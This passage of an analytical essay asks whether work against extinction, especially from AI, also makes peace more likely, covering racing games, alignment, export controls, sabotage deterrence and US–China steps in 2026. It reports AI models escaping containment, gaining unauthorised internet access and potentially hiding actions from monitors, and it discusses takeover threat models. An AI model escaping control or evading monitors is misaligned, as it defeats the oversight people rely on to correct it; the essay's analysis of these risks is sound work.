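| Space settlement | Joint missions | More rivals, with powerful weapons | Probably bad within the solar system |

Joint prevention promotes peace better than unilateral protection does. Efforts are most likely to cause trouble when a state carries them out alone, especially in secret, and most reliable when they give rivals information about each other. But unilateral efforts can also be harmless or even calming if they don't threaten a rival's ability to defend itself or retaliate. A country that puts better locks on its warheads, or moves vulnerable missiles onto submarines so that it need not fire them early in a crisis, makes its rival safer without needing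 the rival's agreement.

The advantage of joint efforts is probably smaller than it looks, because states sign agreements mostly when they already get along. The fairest test is cases where enemies worked together anyway, such as the smallpox campaign, the launch notifications and the space station. In all three, cooperation lasted through very bad relations but didn't spread far beyond its own field. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument depends on some cooperation spreading to quite different technologies, such as AI.

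## Do efforts against extinction by AI slow the arms race or speed it up?

AI differs from the other extinction risks, such as an asteroid impact, because governments and companies can expect to gain from the system that might kill everyone. If they expect it to make them rich or dominant, they have a reason to build it before their rivals do.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz leave AI out of their argument about lesser catastrophes, but they expect a more peaceful world to build AI more carefully. They also think that even the moral view most sceptical of preventing extinction would probably favour preventing extinction by AI, because an uncontrolled AI might settle space in humanity's place. They don't argue that work on AI safety makes the world more peaceful, and whether it does depends on the method.

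### Systems that obey rival owners

An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it acts as its users or designers intend. Alignment research is meant to make powerful systems do this, which is the most direct way to keep an AI from seizing control. But two aligned systems can still fight if their owners are enemies.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five ways AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. The paper defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. Alignment would prevent only one of the five, a takeover by AGI with goals of its own. The others are a malevolent group using an obedient AGI to rule the world, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines without anyone individually intending it.

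Alignment might even make a preventive war more likely. An AI that nobody can control threatens every country, which gives rivals a shared interest in stopping it, whereas an AI that its owner can control mainly threatens everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such a war is most plausible when the leading country can't convincingly promise not to dominate the others, which is an instance of Fearon's commitment problem.

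They model the usual case for racing as a game between two countries. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to both racing. They stress that only the order of these payoffs matters, but the numbers help show what happens when racing is also dangerous.

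Suppose racing carries a chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with 0, and holding back is safe. The table shows the average payoff from racing and how sure a country must be that its rival will hold back for holding back to be the better choice.

| Chance of disaster if one races / both race | Payoff from racing alone | Payoff if both race | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
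| 0% / 0% | 4 | 2 | Never enough |
| 30% / 50% | 2.8 | 1 | 83% |
| 60% / 80% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 22% |

Danger turns the race into Jervis's stag hunt, in which each side will cooperate if it trusts the other enough, and the greater the danger, the less trust is needed. Alignment research reduces the danger, which moves the countries back up the table. If the danger in the bottom row would have persuaded both to hold back, removing it lowers each country's payoff from 3 to 2, because they now race. If they would have raced anyway, removing it raises each payoff from 0.4 to 2. The case for alignment research therefore doesn't depend on it promoting peace, and is strongest when rivals are so reckless that they would race despite the danger.

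Alignment research can also speed up development more directly. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, advocates of racing argue that researchers need the most capable systems to study them, and may need those systems' help to align later ones. A company that accepts this argument can build frontier systems for the sake of safety. Better control also makes a product more useful. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop the technique of training language models on human ratings of their answers, which made chatbots good enough to sell. The technique probably reduced some harms, but it also helped start a commercial race.

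Some alignment work could ease rivalry. Methods for testing whether a system is safe help everyone who uses them, and a developer who publishes a precaution that takes little time or money lets competitors adopt it without falling behind. Designers could also build systems that refuse to help start an aggressive war, whoever gives the order. But rivals would have trouble checking that a system would really refuse, and generals may not want a weapon that can disobey orders.

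### If alignment half works

An AI that doesn't care about people has little reason to keep them alive, and no reason to torment them unless it gains something by doing so. Brian Tomasik has worried more about near misses, in which designers make an AI care about human or animal minds but get some detail badly wrong. Such an AI might, for example, keep people alive against their will or fill the universe with creatures that resemble happy people but suffer. Someone who wants above all to prevent suffering could therefore fear a near miss more than a complete failure.

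Suppose alignment research saves ten futures in which AI would have killed everyone. Nine are worth 50 each, and the tenth is a near miss. If extinction is worth zero, the research does good on balance unless the near miss is worse than −450. Someone who gives no weight to happiness would leave out the gain from the other nine. But they should also count any suffering minds that the uncontrolled AI would have created in all ten, and their suffering could outweigh the near miss.

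Nobody knows how often near misses would occur. A near miss requires an AI that pursues something close to human values and is too powerful for anyone to correct. More careful work should make both near misses and complete failures rarer. An arms race adds to the danger because it rewards developers for releasing systems that seem good enough. Even an AI that fully shared human values could be blackmailed, because an enemy could threaten the people it cares about.

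Partly successful safety work could also lead to the lesser catastrophes that Brauner and Grosse-Holz set aside for AI. If safety measures stop an escaped system only after it has killed a billion people, humanity survives, but people are frightened and governments blame one another. This is far better than extinction for the billions still alive. However, safety work could therefore increase the number of catastrophes that leave survivors, and the survivors' politics might be worse afterwards.

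### Keeping a careful developer ahead

Many people who take the risk of extinction by AI seriously think the safest plan is for the right side to win the arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

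The main tool for keeping China behind has been export controls on the advanced chips needed to train large systems. The safety argument for these controls is that they give a careful developer time for safety work. Suppose the careful developer will finish its system in 24 months and its rival in 30, but proper safety work would take the careful developer another 12. If it does that work, it finishes second. If controls delay the rival by a year, to 42 months, the careful developer can do the work and still finish first, at 36. But if the controls prompt the rival to spend more and recover 8 of the lost months, the rival finishes at 34, and the careful developer must again choose between doing the safety work and finishing first.

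China responded to the controls in December 2024 by banning exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in electronics, to the United States the day after Washington tightened its chip rules. It suspended the ban about a year later. China is also building its own chip industry. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it could buy under licence, while it tried to develop its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. The controls can't be the only reason for China's effort, because Beijing was subsidising its chipmakers long before the controls began.

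Countries are also forming rival groups. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* describes Pax Silica, an American-led group of 26 signatories that wants to depend less on China for AI supplies, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a 37-member group that China launched in July 2026. The editorial compares them to NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but points out that Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration, that Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. So far the groups divide the world much less than the Cold War alliances did.

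A national lead may not make AI developers much more cautious. The leading American companies also compete with one another, and one that is two years ahead of every Chinese developer may be only two months ahead of its nearest American competitor. It can use the national lead for safety only if its American competitors slow down too. The country must also choose to use its lead for safety. Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead as a defence against Chinese models that he says people are using in cyberattacks. That is a reason to stay as far ahead as possible.

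Beijing cannot know that the lead is for safety, because a country that takes more care because it is ahead looks, from outside, much like one preparing to dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race, and they doubt that the winner could dominate the losers as completely as both sides fear. In 2025, they did not think the world was yet in a race to AGI. If they were right, a country that raced because it believed its rival was already racing might have started the race itself.

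The approach does have an advantage. If one developer really is more careful, slowing the other lowers the risk without requiring an agreement, which may never come. Export controls seem most defensible when they delay a dangerous technology without making the target expect defeat, for instance when they come with an offer to ease them in return for limits that both sides can check.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

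In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterring countries from racing for dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. They reason that a country in a hurry to build it will either lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control, which endangers every other country. Its rivals therefore have good reason to wreck the project before it succeeds, and they argue that if every country expects this, none will race to build it.

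Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. Rivals might start by secretly sabotaging a training run and escalate to bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because sabotage is so much easier than protection. To keep it stable, they suggest that countries tell one another which actions would bring which response, build data centres far from cities, and let others see what happens inside them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that such a regime may arise by default, and adds that it is stable only if each side can both see the other's projects and disable them.

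The threat has to be quite reliable to deter a country. Suppose the country values winning at 100 and the resources it would spend on the attempt at 30. The attempt is then worthwhile unless rivals can stop it more than 70 per cent of the time. A few computer viruses may not be that reliable, so a rival might need to threaten missile strikes.

But the threat of sabotage becomes less believable as the war it could start becomes more destructive. If the rival would lose 100 from the leader's victory and 400 from a war, and sabotage has a 10 per cent chance of starting that war, the expected loss from sabotage is 40, and it may well be worth it. If the war would be nuclear and the rival would lose 2,000, the expected loss is 200. The rival would then do better to let the leader win, and the leader, knowing this, can carry on.

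This problem takes a different form in nuclear deterrence, where a state threatens to retaliate only after an attack, which is unmistakable. Sabotage of an AI project has to come before the danger is certain, and the chips it targets could be in use for designing medicines. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has argued that states will find it harder to observe one another's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. States that act on weak evidence will sometimes attack harmless projects, but waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late.

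Governments have mostly stopped short of attacking their rivals' nuclear programmes. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964 without causing a war. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor, Saddam Hussein expanded his weapons programme in secret. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Iran didn't go to war over the attack, and it soon replaced the centrifuges. These cases suggest that covert sabotage need not lead to war, but usually only delays a weapons programme.

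The time gained could still be very valuable, and fear of sabotage might bring governments to negotiate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the great dangers of AI, but they accept that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" might be part of an alternative to racing. However, deterrence slows the race by making governments fear attack, and if it fails, the result is a conflict between great powers, perhaps a nuclear one. It therefore gives little support to the hope that preventing extinction also leads away from war.

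### Limits that rivals can check

In the game with a 30 per cent chance of disaster for a lone racer and 50 per cent for two, each country needs to be 83 per cent sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. A promise alone is unlikely to give it that much confidence. Inspections might, so an agreement that includes them could slow a race between countries that don't like each other.

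Inspectors have some help because training a leading AI system takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips to uranium and propose keeping them from terrorists by recording shipments, checking inventories and adding features that reveal a chip's location. Governments could use the same records to check on each other.

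But the same chip can run hospital software or train an AI to design weapons, so counting chips doesn't reveal what they are used for. Inspectors who examined the programs would see commercial and military secrets, and the same objection helped defeat inspections of biological laboratories. Better software also lets developers do more with fewer chips, so a limit that fits today's methods might allow something dangerous in five years, and rivals would have to keep renegotiating it.

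Somebody then has to decide how to respond to an apparent violation. Suppose that 5 per cent of countries cheat, and that an inspection catches 90 per cent of cheats but wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest countries. Then 1,000 inspections would produce 45 correct accusations and about 48 false ones, so an accusation is slightly more likely to be false than true. A second, independent inspection of each accused country, of the same quality, would leave about 41 correct accusations and 2 or 3 false ones. A treaty that allows time for a second inspection is therefore much safer than one that demands an immediate response, but the faster AI improves, the less time there is.

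Sanctions might be enough against a poor country, though perhaps not against one that expects to dominate the world within a year. In a 2023 article for *Time*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries which had agreed to stop should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A treaty enforced this way ultimately relies on attacks, as deterrence by sabotage does. But governments would have agreed beforehand on what to forbid and who judges the evidence, which makes mistaken attacks less likely. A country that never signed might still regard a strike as aggression.

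Of these strategies, only negotiated limits would both slow every competitor and reassure them. But they need the most trust at the start. A government can use deterrence and export controls even if its rival refuses to talk, which is a large part of their appeal.

### What companies did in 2026

AI alarmed companies and governments several times in 2026. The table separates what they had done by early December from what they had only agreed to or announced.

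| Step | State of affairs | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Done, and over within weeks at OpenAI | Brief, at single companies |
| White House accord | Six companies signed, voluntarily | None required |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed, with some talks held | None so far |
| Human control of military AI | Described by an American official | None |
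| US–China "joint guardrails" | Announced without details | Unknown |
| Tighter American chip controls | In force | Aimed only at China |

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training started again on 1 October, after the company tightened security and cut its systems off from the internet. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors.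 OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its main safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

These pauses don't fit the simplest model of a race, in which a company with close competitors never stops. OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, since it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and could face lawsuits or regulation if the activity continued. But each company paused over problems in its own systems, not because of an agreement with the other, and OpenAI resumed when it judged that it had dealt with its problems.

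Some company leaders called for a joint slowdown. In September, two months after an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

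The companies came closest to coordinating when one matched another's promise about evaluators. Keeping those promises would also let outsiders see what each company is doing, which any later agreement on pace would need. Nobody who praised the idea of slowing down specified how fast development should go.

Later that month, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's AI company signed a one-page accord with Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the controls are supposed to prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, and to monitor risks from biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. The law firm notes that Trump called the approach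 "self-policing".

The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have held a board review by then as well (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). If they keep these commitments, the accord could reduce accidents at all six companies without any of them losing ground to the others, because all would be taking the same precautions. It doesn't call for any of them to build more slowly, and no Chinese company signed it.

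### What the two governments did

The Atlantic Council, an American research institute, wrote in *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's September meeting. Xi used his visit to urge safeguards, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) found that officials from the two countries had already begun to discuss guardrails while Trump was rejecting them in public.

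The meeting produced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune (2026), in *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*). In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to establish the incident channel. He also warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times (2026), in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

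If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese government network without being told to, the intrusion would look to Chinese officials like an attack by the United States. A quick and believable explanation through the incident channel might stop China from retaliating. Like the nuclear hotlines, though, the channel wouldn't limit what either side builds.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments have not explained which operations count as major, what a human would have to do, or how anyone would check. Joe Biden and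 Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024, which both governments put in writing, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump announced the next day that he and Xi were going to "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the countries would negotiate them. The announcement was still a change for a president who had said that regulation would help China win the race. But around the same time he repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" (quoted by VOA), and joint limits with China would be hard to enforce without some form of international regulation.

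The United States also tightened its chip controls that week. The new rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres there. It exempts companies with American headquarters and took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The dispute didn't stop the meeting, so talks and technological rivalry can evidently continue at the same time. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two presidents were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

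Fear of catastrophe has therefore led to communication and some private caution, but not yet to the most important kind of coordination, in which each side accepts a limit because the other does. The only firm restriction that either government placed on the other's AI development was imposed for competitive reasons. It is still early, and coordination was slow to start in the Cold War too. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit their strategic weapons until 1972. Governments may not have nine years to reach a similar agreement on AI.

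This record strengthens the case for alignment research. The main risk such research posed to peace was that it might remove a danger that would otherwise lead rivals to hold back, but in 2026 that danger did very little to restrain them.

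## Does preventing extinction save the more violent worlds?

So far, a future saved from extinction has counted as worth the same as any other surviving future. That would be reasonable if extinction happened at random. But a world war is more likely among people who are prone to fight, so preventing one may mostly save violent futures.

The economist Philip Trammell raised this possibility in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018). Violence may keep declining until people stop fighting altogether, or some anger and impulsiveness may always remain and keep producing world wars and mass torture. The first kind of future might be very good and the second worse than nothing, and a war that ended humanity would mostly remove futures of the second kind. Trammell compares the risk of such a war to a fuse, which cuts off the power before the house burns down.

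An asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful world as a violent one. Trammell argues that a campaign against nuclear war, by contrast, saves humanity only if there would otherwise have been a nuclear war. If it does save humanity, the world was more dangerous than people had thought, even if nobody ever finds out. Someone who expects the future to be good on average might therefore support asteroid deflection but oppose the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers. Trammell offers this as an illustration and doesn't recommend it.

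The same reasoning applies to other risks. One commenter on the article pointed out that alignment research decides the outcome only if alignment is possible but hard enough that developers wouldn't manage it anyway. In worlds where the research is decisive, some developers would have built a dangerous system without it, so it is especially important there to also make developers care about safety.

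### A worked example

Suppose our world is equally likely to be peaceful or violent. If it is peaceful, it has a 2 per cent chance of a war that kills everyone, and its future is worth 100 if it survives. If it is violent, the chance of such a war is 18 per cent, and its future is worth −50 if it survives. If extinction is worth 0, the expected value of the future is 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.82 × (−50) = 28.5.

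Suppose an effort halves the risk of war in both kinds of world. It adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a surviving peaceful world and 4.5 points to the chance of a surviving violent one. Nine in ten of the futures it saves are violent, so the average value of all the futures it saves is −35. The chance of survival rises from 90 to 95 per cent, but the expected value of the future falls to 26.75. An asteroid shield would save both kinds of world equally, so the futures it saved would have an average value of 25 if nothing else destroyed them.

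These numbers are only illustrative. The table changes one of them at a time, keeping the rest as they were.

| Version of the example | Average value of the futures saved from war | Change in expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −35 | −1.75 |
| Both war risks ten times smaller | −35 | −0.175 |
| War risks of 8% and 12% instead of 2% and 18% | 10 | +0.5 |
| Nine in ten possible worlds peaceful | 25 | +0.45 |
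| Violent futures worth −10 | 1 | +0.05 |
| Violent futures worth 50 | 55 | +2.75 |

Whether the effort does good or harm depends on how bad violent futures are, how common they are, and how much more likely they are than peaceful ones to end in war. The overall risk of war affects only the size of the result. The original version's average risk of 10 per cent is far above 80,000 Hours' upper estimate of 2 per cent for existential damage from war, but lowering it would not turn good into harm or harm into good. If violent futures are worth −50, the effort does harm only if it saves more than two of them for each peaceful one.

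The value of a violent future is the least certain of these inputs. In the original version, halving the risk of war is worthwhile if that value is above about −11. A war like the Second World War every century would be terrible, but most people would still live most of their lives in peace, and few people think the twentieth century was worse than an empty planet. For a violent future to have a value of −50, it would have to involve much more harm than past wars caused, for instance through torture on a vast scale.

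If violent futures are worth less than peaceful ones but are still good, preventing war remains worthwhile. In the last row of the table, a future saved from war is worth 55 on average, while one saved from an asteroid is worth 75. Trammell notes that such a difference could affect which risk deserves more effort. But a difference of about a quarter would rarely decide that, because extinction by asteroid is much less likely than by war.

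### What would a war reveal about people?

Trammell's example assumes that a war of extinction would show that people are incurably violent. Several commenters disputed this. One pointed out that much of the danger comes from accidents. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. If that false alarm had started a nuclear war, the war would have been partly caused by a design fault, which could occur in a peaceful world too.

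Trammell accepted that much of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's work probably reduces the risk of accidents, and so might not differ much from asteroid deflection. In his view, though, any part that prevents deliberate war still favours violent worlds. Even accidents aren't completely random, since a false alarm is dangerous only when rivals have missiles ready and expect an attack. The Soviet officer on duty in 1983, for example, had to judge the alarm at a time of great tension between the superpowers. Preventing accidents therefore probably saves worlds that are, on average, more violent than those an asteroid shield saves but less violent than those saved by preventing deliberate war.

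Another commenter argued that behaviour depends heavily on circumstances, which people can change. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, but a war between them is now almost unthinkable. If the First World War had ended humanity, it would have been poor evidence of how French and German people would have behaved a century later. The commenter expected that people would learn to control their violent inclinations much better within decades or centuries, if they survived that long.

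In the worked example, halving the risk of war is worthwhile if at least 26 per cent of the violent worlds it saves later become peaceful without further help, because the average violent world saved is then worth more than −11. Trammell thought the commenter had a good argument against relying on his nuclear example. But he still held that the value of a future can depend on which disaster people have just prevented, for reasons that need not involve human psychology.

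Someone might also take their own decision to work against extinction as a hopeful sign. Suppose people take up such work in 10 per cent of peaceful worlds but only 5 per cent of violent ones. Seeing people do the work should then raise one's estimate of the chance that the world is peaceful from 50 to 67 per cent. Trammell says that whether this should affect the decision depends on a dispute in decision theory, on which he does not take a side. Under causal decision theory, only an act's effects matter, and working against extinction doesn't turn a violent world into a peaceful one. Evidential decision theory also includes what the act reveals about the world. With these numbers, the expected value of the future is about 51 if people take up the work and 27 if they don't, so evidential decision theory recommends it. Under causal decision theory, halving the risk of war is still harmful.

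### Preventing wars by changing the people who would fight them

The example also assumes that the effort leaves violent people as violent as before. A stronger nuclear deterrent might work this way, by making war too dangerous to start. But an effort that prevented war by making people more cooperative would improve some of the worlds it saved.

In the original version, the effort lowers the expected value of the future by 1.75. With the risk of war halved, a world is worth 99 on average if peaceful and −45.5 if violent, a difference of 144.5. The effort makes up for the loss if it also turns about 1.2 per cent of all worlds (1.75 ÷ 144.5) from violent to peaceful, or about one violent world in 41. With risks ten times smaller, 0.12 per cent of all worlds is enough.

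Trammell asked in his article how far success at such work would be evidence of a good future. He partly answered this in a reply to a commenter who favoured extending people's moral concern to more beings. He said that extending moral concern lowers the risk of extinction only if it first makes people better, so the worlds it saves are disproportionately good. Most of the efforts that Brauner and Grosse-Holz call broad work similarly. The selection effect is therefore a stronger objection to narrow measures, which stop a war without removing the hostility behind it.

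Narrow measures also prevent global catastrophes that leave survivors, a benefit the example omits. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, argues that this benefit could make it worthwhile to reduce the sources of extinction risk even if the future were worse than extinction.

This benefit could easily outweigh the selection effect. In the version with risks ten times smaller, suppose nine wars leave survivors for every one that kills everyone, as the 2008 Oxford survey's answers on nuclear war imply. Halving the risk of both kinds of war then lowers the chance of extinction by 0.5 percentage points and the chance of a catastrophe with survivors by 4.5 percentage points. This is worthwhile if the average catastrophe with survivors would have lowered the value of the future by at least 4 points, for example from −50 to −54.

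One opposing argument is that if humanity recovers quickly from a collapse, it might be better for a violent civilisation to destroy itself before it has weapons that could kill everyone, because humanity would get another chance to become peaceful. The commenter who raised this idea remembered something similar from the work of Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes.

That argument works only if the violence comes from a particular society and not from human nature, since otherwise the next civilisation would be just as violent. But a society's habits can also change without a collapse. So the argument also requires that a new civilisation be much more likely to turn out peaceful than the old one was to reform, and that the gain outweigh the deaths from the collapse.

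### Are civilisations that survive better coordinated?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz draw a more hopeful conclusion from the link between violence and extinction. Avoiding many extinction risks takes coordination, so they expect a civilisation that survives long enough to settle space to be "quite coordinated". They argue that its powerful members will therefore probably live well, because they will have good ways to settle disputes.

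This can be true even if Trammell is right. Suppose the risks in the original example, 2 per cent for peaceful worlds and 18 per cent for violent ones, recur in each of ten centuries. About 82 per cent of peaceful worlds survive, but only 14 per cent of violent ones. Peaceful worlds then make up 86 per cent of the survivors, up from half of the worlds at the start. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are describing all the survivors, while Trammell is describing only the worlds that survive because somebody prevented a war, most of which are violent.

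But preventing wars also makes the hopeful inference less reliable. If people halved the risk of war in every one of those ten centuries, 90 per cent of peaceful worlds and 39 per cent of violent ones would survive. The share of peaceful worlds among the survivors would fall from 86 to 70 per cent. The better a civilisation is at avoiding destruction without becoming more peaceful, the less we can learn about its character from its survival.

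The inference also holds only if violent civilisations have enough time to destroy themselves. After one century at the original risks, 54 per cent of the surviving worlds are peaceful, hardly more than at the start. A violent civilisation might survive long enough to settle other planets, and a single war could not then easily destroy it.

Good coordination among the powerful also doesn't protect beings that can't fight back. For these beings, Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely instead on the hope that future agents will care about them at least a little.

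### When survival multiplies suffering

The case for prioritizing extinction prevention depends on the assumption that human survival and expansion into space would be highly positive, as an essay by the Sentience Institute points out. People with suffering-focused views often reject that assumption.

Suppose that only suffering matters, and that a peaceful future in the worked example contains 10 units of it, a violent one contains 100, and extinction contains none. Halving the risk of war raises expected suffering from 45.9 to 50.45 units. To offset this, the effort would have to turn 5.6 per cent of all worlds from violent to peaceful, nearly five times as many as before. On this view, an asteroid shield also increases suffering, because the worlds it saves contain some.

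*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that settling space would probably multiply suffering even if humans kept control of the future, for instance by spreading wild animals to other planets. Total suffering from war could also grow, even if humanity became more peaceful. Suppose war makes one person in a thousand miserable on a planet of 10 billion, which is 10 million people. If humanity became ten times more peaceful but settled 10,000 planets with equally large populations, war would make one person in 10,000 miserable, or 10 billion people in total.

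Reducing the rate of violence is therefore not enough if the same effort makes settlement much more likely. But many efforts to prevent extinction would change the chance of settlement only slightly. They might also prevent the reckless race that Brian Tomasik, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, feared could follow a catastrophe.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz looked for the moral view most sceptical of preventing extinction. It gives great weight to avoiding bad things, is very unlikely to change on reflection, and differs greatly from what most people value. They thought someone with this view would probably find targeted work against extinction "somewhat unexciting or neutral", with a lot of uncertainty.

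The philosopher Simon Knutsson objects to some extinction prevention without adding up all the suffering and happiness. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* (2025), he asks when it is acceptable to expose others to risk. A driver may reasonably put pedestrians in slightly more danger to get a badly injured person to hospital, but the same danger would be much harder to justify if the purpose were only to give a passenger more pleasure. Knutsson calls a gain like the passenger's a pure benefit, because it doesn't reduce anything bad.

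He thinks preserving humanity for the sake of future happiness resembles the second case. The people who suffered in a terrible future could not have agreed to the risk. They also would not have had a chance of the happy life that was supposed to justify it, because different people would have existed in the good future. Present people might also be imposing the risk partly to save their own lives and projects.

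This argument also seems to apply to parenthood. Parents expose a child to some risk of terrible suffering without its consent, and most people don't think this is usually wrong. A defender of Knutsson's view could reply that the risks of a future spread across space are far larger. But that reply depends on estimates of how likely and how severe those risks are, which the argument seemed to avoid.

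Knutsson would generally limit work against extinction to measures that also reduce the risk of vast suffering, or at least don't increase it. One of his examples is avoiding great wars, because he regards conflict as perhaps the most prominent risk factor for s-risks. He therefore supports one of the main kinds of work that Trammell's example calls into question.

### Why not hasten extinction?

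If the future would probably be worse than nothing, it may seem to follow that people should help bring about extinction. An argument of this kind doesn't require a suffering-focused view, because someone very averse to risk might prefer the certainty of extinction to a gamble between a good future and a terrible one.

The worked example starts with a 49 per cent chance of a peaceful future worth 100, a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 41 per cent chance of a violent future worth −50. Someone who doesn't mind risk values this gamble at 28.5. A cautious person might start from the worst outcome, −50, and square each chance of doing better. The 59 per cent chance of gaining at least 50 then counts as about 35 per cent, and the 49 per cent chance of gaining another 100 counts as 24 per cent. The gamble is worth −50 + 17.4 + 24 = −8.6 to this person, so extinction, which is worth zero,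 seems better.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, examine an argument that risk aversion supports strong precautions, which might include hastening extinction, but they suggest that people should not work to hasten it. The calculation also depends heavily on its inputs. If the violent future were worth −10 instead of −50, the same cautious chooser would value the gamble at 17.5 and prefer survival.

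Defenders of suffering-focused views have their own reasons to reject hastening extinction. Knutsson says we should treat involuntary extinction by mass death like any other involuntary mass death, and take into account the suffering of those who die. He doesn't count the loss of future happiness as a further disaster, but the deaths of billions of people would still be billions of personal disasters. His rule against exposing people to great harm without their consent also forbids forcing extinction on them.

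A strict consequentialist who counts only suffering may have to accept that a painless and certain extinction would be better than a terrible future. In practice, nobody could know that those were the only two options. The future might turn out well, or people might reject the suffering-focused view after more thought, and extinction would leave no chance to correct the mistake. People who care about reducing suffering also need others' help with shared causes, and an attempt to end humanity would turn those others against them, since nearly everyone else wants it to survive.

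An attempt to cause extinction would also probably fail and make the world more dangerous. Even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who would have good reason to fear one another and might rearm before they trusted one another again.

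## Is it better to work on peace directly?

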